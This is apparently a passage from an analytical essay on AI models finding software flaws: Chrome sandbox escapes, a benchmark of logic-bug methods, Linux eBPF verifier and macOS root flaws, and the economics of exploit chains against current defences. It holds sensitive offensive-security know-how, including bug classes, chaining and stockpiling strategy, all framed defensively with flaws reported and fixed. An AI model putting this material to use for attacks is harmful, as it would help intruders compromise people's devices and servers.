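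Chrome's chain does come from a large set of flaws. Baran reports that Anthropic's work led Google to assign 62 public identifiers, all for flaws rated high or critical, including 13 sandbox escapes. In the earlier model, where defenders fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month, a saved flaw has a 28% chance of lasting a year. If defenders found each flaw independently, someone who had saved 13 escapes would have about a 99% chance of still having at least one after a year. Stockpiling chains is hard with only one flaw of each kind, but much easier when a model supplies a dozen. Anthropic reported these 13 escapes rather than saving them, and Chrome 156 fixed them all.

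### How much people contributed

Anthropic disclosed little about how much of the work people did. The Hacker News quotes it as saying the attacks took "initial prompting" and "little human involvement", with no account of what people did at each step. The initial prompt could have been one sentence or a detailed brief. XBOW disclosed more about what people did for its August chain.

Baran adds that Anthropic ran many scanning agents in parallel and checked each finding with a standard process. People presumably built that process, even if nobody guided any particular exploit. "Little human involvement" could therefore still include a lot of preparation, as with XBOW's six days.

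Outsiders can confirm some of the results. Apple and Google credit Anthropic and Claude for specific fixes, although Google's release notes don't credit them for all 62 flaws. Other public records match Anthropic's account less well. The Windows entry names a different component and doesn't credit a finder. It also dates the fix to April, while Anthropic says the work took place over the past few months. The Linux entry doesn't mention multipath TCP. These records may just describe the same bugs differently, but only Anthropic's account links them to the attacks.

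The main claim, that one model found several separate flaws and combined them, also rests on Anthropic's account. Anthropic says only a few specialist teams could do this before. XBOW's experience makes the claim more plausible, because commercially available models had already done much of the same work by August.

### Why logic bugs are harder to check

The Pixel attack raises the question of whether AI finds logic bugs as readily as memory errors. Much of the public evidence on AI and security concerns memory errors, partly because researchers can verify them easily. A standard tool reports any invalid memory access, so a working test case proves the error is real. Carlini and colleagues give this ease of verification as one reason they concentrate on memory errors. All 112 bugs they sent to Mozilla in an earlier search were real, though many weren't vulnerabilities.

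A logic bug seldom leaves such a trace. The program runs normally but gives a wrong answer or grants a request it should have refused. To recognise the mistake, someone has to know the rule, or invariant, that the program broke, and often nobody has written it down.

Anthropic published a study of this problem on 2 December 2026. It tested four methods:

- **Agentic code review:** the model reads the source code, forms suspicions and tests them.
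- **Informal correctness proofs:** the model tries to prove that the code obeys a rule, and looks for a bug wherever the proof fails.
- **AI-assisted fuzzing:** the model writes checks for a fuzzer, which then tries huge numbers of inputs.
- **AI-driven symbolic execution:** a tool treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out which values would break the rule.

*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the test. The researchers used 21 logic bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026: nine in the SQLite database, eight in an image library and four in two compression programs. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each fix. Each method had three runs per bug, with up to 1,000 inputs per run. A run succeeded if any input made the old and fixed versions behave differently.

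| Method | Bugs found when told the rule | Bugs found without being told |
|---|---|---|
| Informal proofs | 21 | 8 |
| Agentic code review | 20 | 11 |
| Symbolic execution | 13 | 0 |
| Fuzzing | 1 | 0 |

The 13 bugs credited to symbolic execution overstate the method's contribution, because the model found them while reading the source code and the symbolic tool confirmed only two. Fuzzing has found huge numbers of memory errors over the years, but it did badly here even when the model knew the rule. In the methods that worked, the model mostly read code and reasoned about it.

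Without the rule, code review fell from 20 bugs to 11 and proofs from 21 to 8. This could favour defenders, because developers know what their program is supposed to do and can tell the model, while an attacker has to infer it from the code or documentation. The advantage is smaller for open-source projects that publish their rules, and it disappears if the developers have forgotten them.

The success rate was 52% (11 of 21 bugs), but with so small a sample, the true rate for similar bugs could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 74%. The three-bug gap between code review and proofs in the blind test could easily be due to chance.

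Newer models did much better in the blind test of code review. Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15, and all three came out within little more than a year. Some of the improvement may come from memorization, since the bugs were public and *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) notes that newer models remember some of them. But the models also found 316 other bugs in the old code. Of these, 189 were already known or fixed, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127 to developers. Models can't have learned those 127 from published fixes, so they are better evidence of ability than the benchmark scores. But these are bugs in general, and many may be useless to an attacker.

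The benchmark also made checking easier than it would be in a real search, because the researchers could compare each program's output with that of its fixed version. Someone looking for an unknown bug has no fixed version, so a person often has to decide whether the behaviour is wrong. Faisal reports that when Claude produced its counterexamples to Rust's guarantees, a batch of candidates had to wait for checking so that developers wouldn't receive many poor reports. Such checking raises c, the cost of each attempt in the cost model, for defenders and attackers alike.

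Checking a logic bug may be easier for an attacker than for a developer. An attacker who wants administrator rights can test whether the exploit grants them without knowing the intended rule. This makes security logic bugs more suitable for automation than bugs that make a database return wrong answers, at least when the attacker's goal is easy to test.

### Logic bugs in Linux and macOS

Anthropic also used the methods on current software and found the most flaws in Linux's eBPF verifier. eBPF lets users load small programs into the kernel, for example to monitor network traffic. Before the kernel runs one, the verifier checks that it can't do anything dangerous. A mistake in the verifier's logic can let a harmful program run in the kernel, the most privileged part of the system.

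The proof method found more than 100 cases in which the verifier broke its own guarantees. One, present since 2020, let a local user gain higher privileges. According to Antipov, the verifier wrongly applied a pointer rule to a comparison that checked only half of the value, and so approved an unsafe memory read. Kernel developers have received all the reports and have been releasing fixes. Some of the cases may not be exploitable, since a broken guarantee doesn't always help an attacker.

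This kind of flaw makes the boundary between logic bugs and memory corruption less clear. The verifier can use memory safely and still approve a program that doesn't. As with V8's compiler, rewriting the verifier in Rust wouldn't make its decisions sound. Proving those decisions correct would address the problem directly.

In macOS, Claude found a race condition in a helper program that runs with root privileges for Finder. Any local user could become root with this single logic bug, and Antipov reports that the new hardware memory protections did not stop the attack. Calif's exploit against Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) needed two memory flaws and expert work to get from an ordinary account to root. Apple fixed those flaws and the race condition in macOS 26.6.

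A third finding was a flaw in Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that checks firmware before the chip runs it. An attacker who already controlled another component could replace the firmware after it was checked but before it was loaded. The developers have fixed the flaw. XBOW's image flaw also relied on data changing after a program had measured it, so this pattern can cause either a logic bug or memory corruption, depending on what the program does next.

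### Does hardening push attackers towards logic bugs?

Memory-safety hardening should push attackers toward attacks that need no memory corruption, if they choose the cheapest reliable route. Suppose one stage of an exploit chain costs $100,000 through memory corruption and $300,000 through a logic bug. If hardening makes memory corruption ten times as expensive, attackers can switch to the logic bug, so the stage costs $300,000 rather than $1 million. If AI then cuts the cost of both routes by 90%, the stage costs $30,000, less than the $100,000 it cost before the hardening.

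Little public evidence shows that attackers have switched away from memory corruption on a large scale. The Chrome zero-day that attackers exploited in November was a use-after-free, and the Coruna kit still attacks iPhones through memory corruption in the browser engine. Memory-safety flaws have fallen below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities, but that figure counts reported flaws, not the ones attackers chose to exploit. The iPhone kits also target older software, so they would be slow to reflect a change caused by MIE.

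Memory corruption may remain popular because control over a program's memory can often let an attacker do everything the program can do, while a logic bug usually gives access only to what a particular faulty check protected. The Pixel flaws, for instance, allowed someone to copy files over USB, but a spy who wants to listen through the microphone from another country would need something else.

The supply of logic bugs also varies between systems. A desktop computer has many privileged helper programs that ordinary software can contact, while a page in a browser's renderer can reach far less. Attackers can therefore probably switch to logic bugs more easily at the last stage of an attack on a computer than at the first stage of a remote attack on a phone.

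As of December 2026, AI seems to find logic bugs less easily than memory errors, but the gap is closing quickly. The best model found 15 of 21 logic bugs without being told the rule, although checking logic bugs still takes more work than checking memory errors. If a defender works only on memory safety, a growing share of the remaining risk will probably be in code that uses memory correctly.

### How ordinary intrusions begin

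Most attackers don't have to get past the defences of a current phone. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI tools, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to better ones. The NCSC described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

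AI seems to have helped these attackers do more of what they already did. If a shortage of exploit chains had been holding them back, the first visible effect of AI would probably have been new chains. However, the NCSC's evidence covers only attacks that somebody noticed, so it is least likely to include an expensive chain used quietly against a few people.

Older figures help explain why exploit chains matter so little to ordinary intruders. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers breaches up to October 2024, before models could build such chains. Leaving aside breaches caused by staff errors or misuse, attackers began with stolen or guessed credentials in 22% of cases, an exploited vulnerability in 20% and phishing in 16%. AI may have changed these shares since, most likely by making exploitation more common.

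Even on generous assumptions, memory safety would have stopped only a minority of those breaches. If memory errors had made up 70% of the exploited vulnerabilities, the usual industry figure for large C and C++ programs, they would account for 14% of the breaches (0.2 × 0.7). Many of these errors would have been single flaws in equipment connected directly to the internet, with no browser sandbox. The Linux attack would have been of this kind, since one flaw in a reachable service gave root access directly.

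The number of flaws in a chain is therefore a poor measure of safety for a company running such servers. Installing the Linux fix of 15 October, or turning off multipath TCP where nobody uses it, would have protected the company more than any barrier inside an employee's browser. Strong login protection would address the largest group in Verizon's figures, which memory safety cannot address.

### Where attackers still need a chain

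An attacker who wants lasting, silent access to an up-to-date phone from a distance still usually has to get through every stage of an exploit chain. According to Calif, Coruna had to cross a series of barriers, from the browser engine to the kernel, before it could install spyware. A stolen password might open the owner's online backups, but it doesn't put software on the phone that can listen to calls. The owner may never click on a suspicious link, and crashes could reveal the attack.

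Even here, whether an attacker needs a chain depends on the goal. Someone who has seized the phone can try flaws in the lock screen instead, as with the Pixel 9. Someone who wants only webmail may not need to get past the browser, as with Safari. Another barrier around the kernel would do little to stop either attacker.

When an attack still needs a chain of exploits, the skill of joining them is less scarce than it was. People at XBOW did this with a commercial model, and Anthropic's model apparently did it with little help. The attacker still has to find a usable flaw for every stage, so barriers that leave few usable flaws, such as MIE or a very small attack surface, matter more than barriers that only add tedious work.

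Many attackers also lack access to the strongest models. The model behind the October attacks was unreleased, while the attackers the NCSC described were using cheap or illicitly resold tools. For now, groups with the strongest models can search for new exploit chains against current phones, while the much larger number without them can only reuse old ones. That gap could narrow quickly, because open models have also been improving.

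Criminals with leaked exploit kits don't have to build a chain, so the need to chain exploits mainly holds back attackers who want remote control of a current, fully updated device. These attackers include the government customers of spyware companies, who can pay millions of dollars for access.
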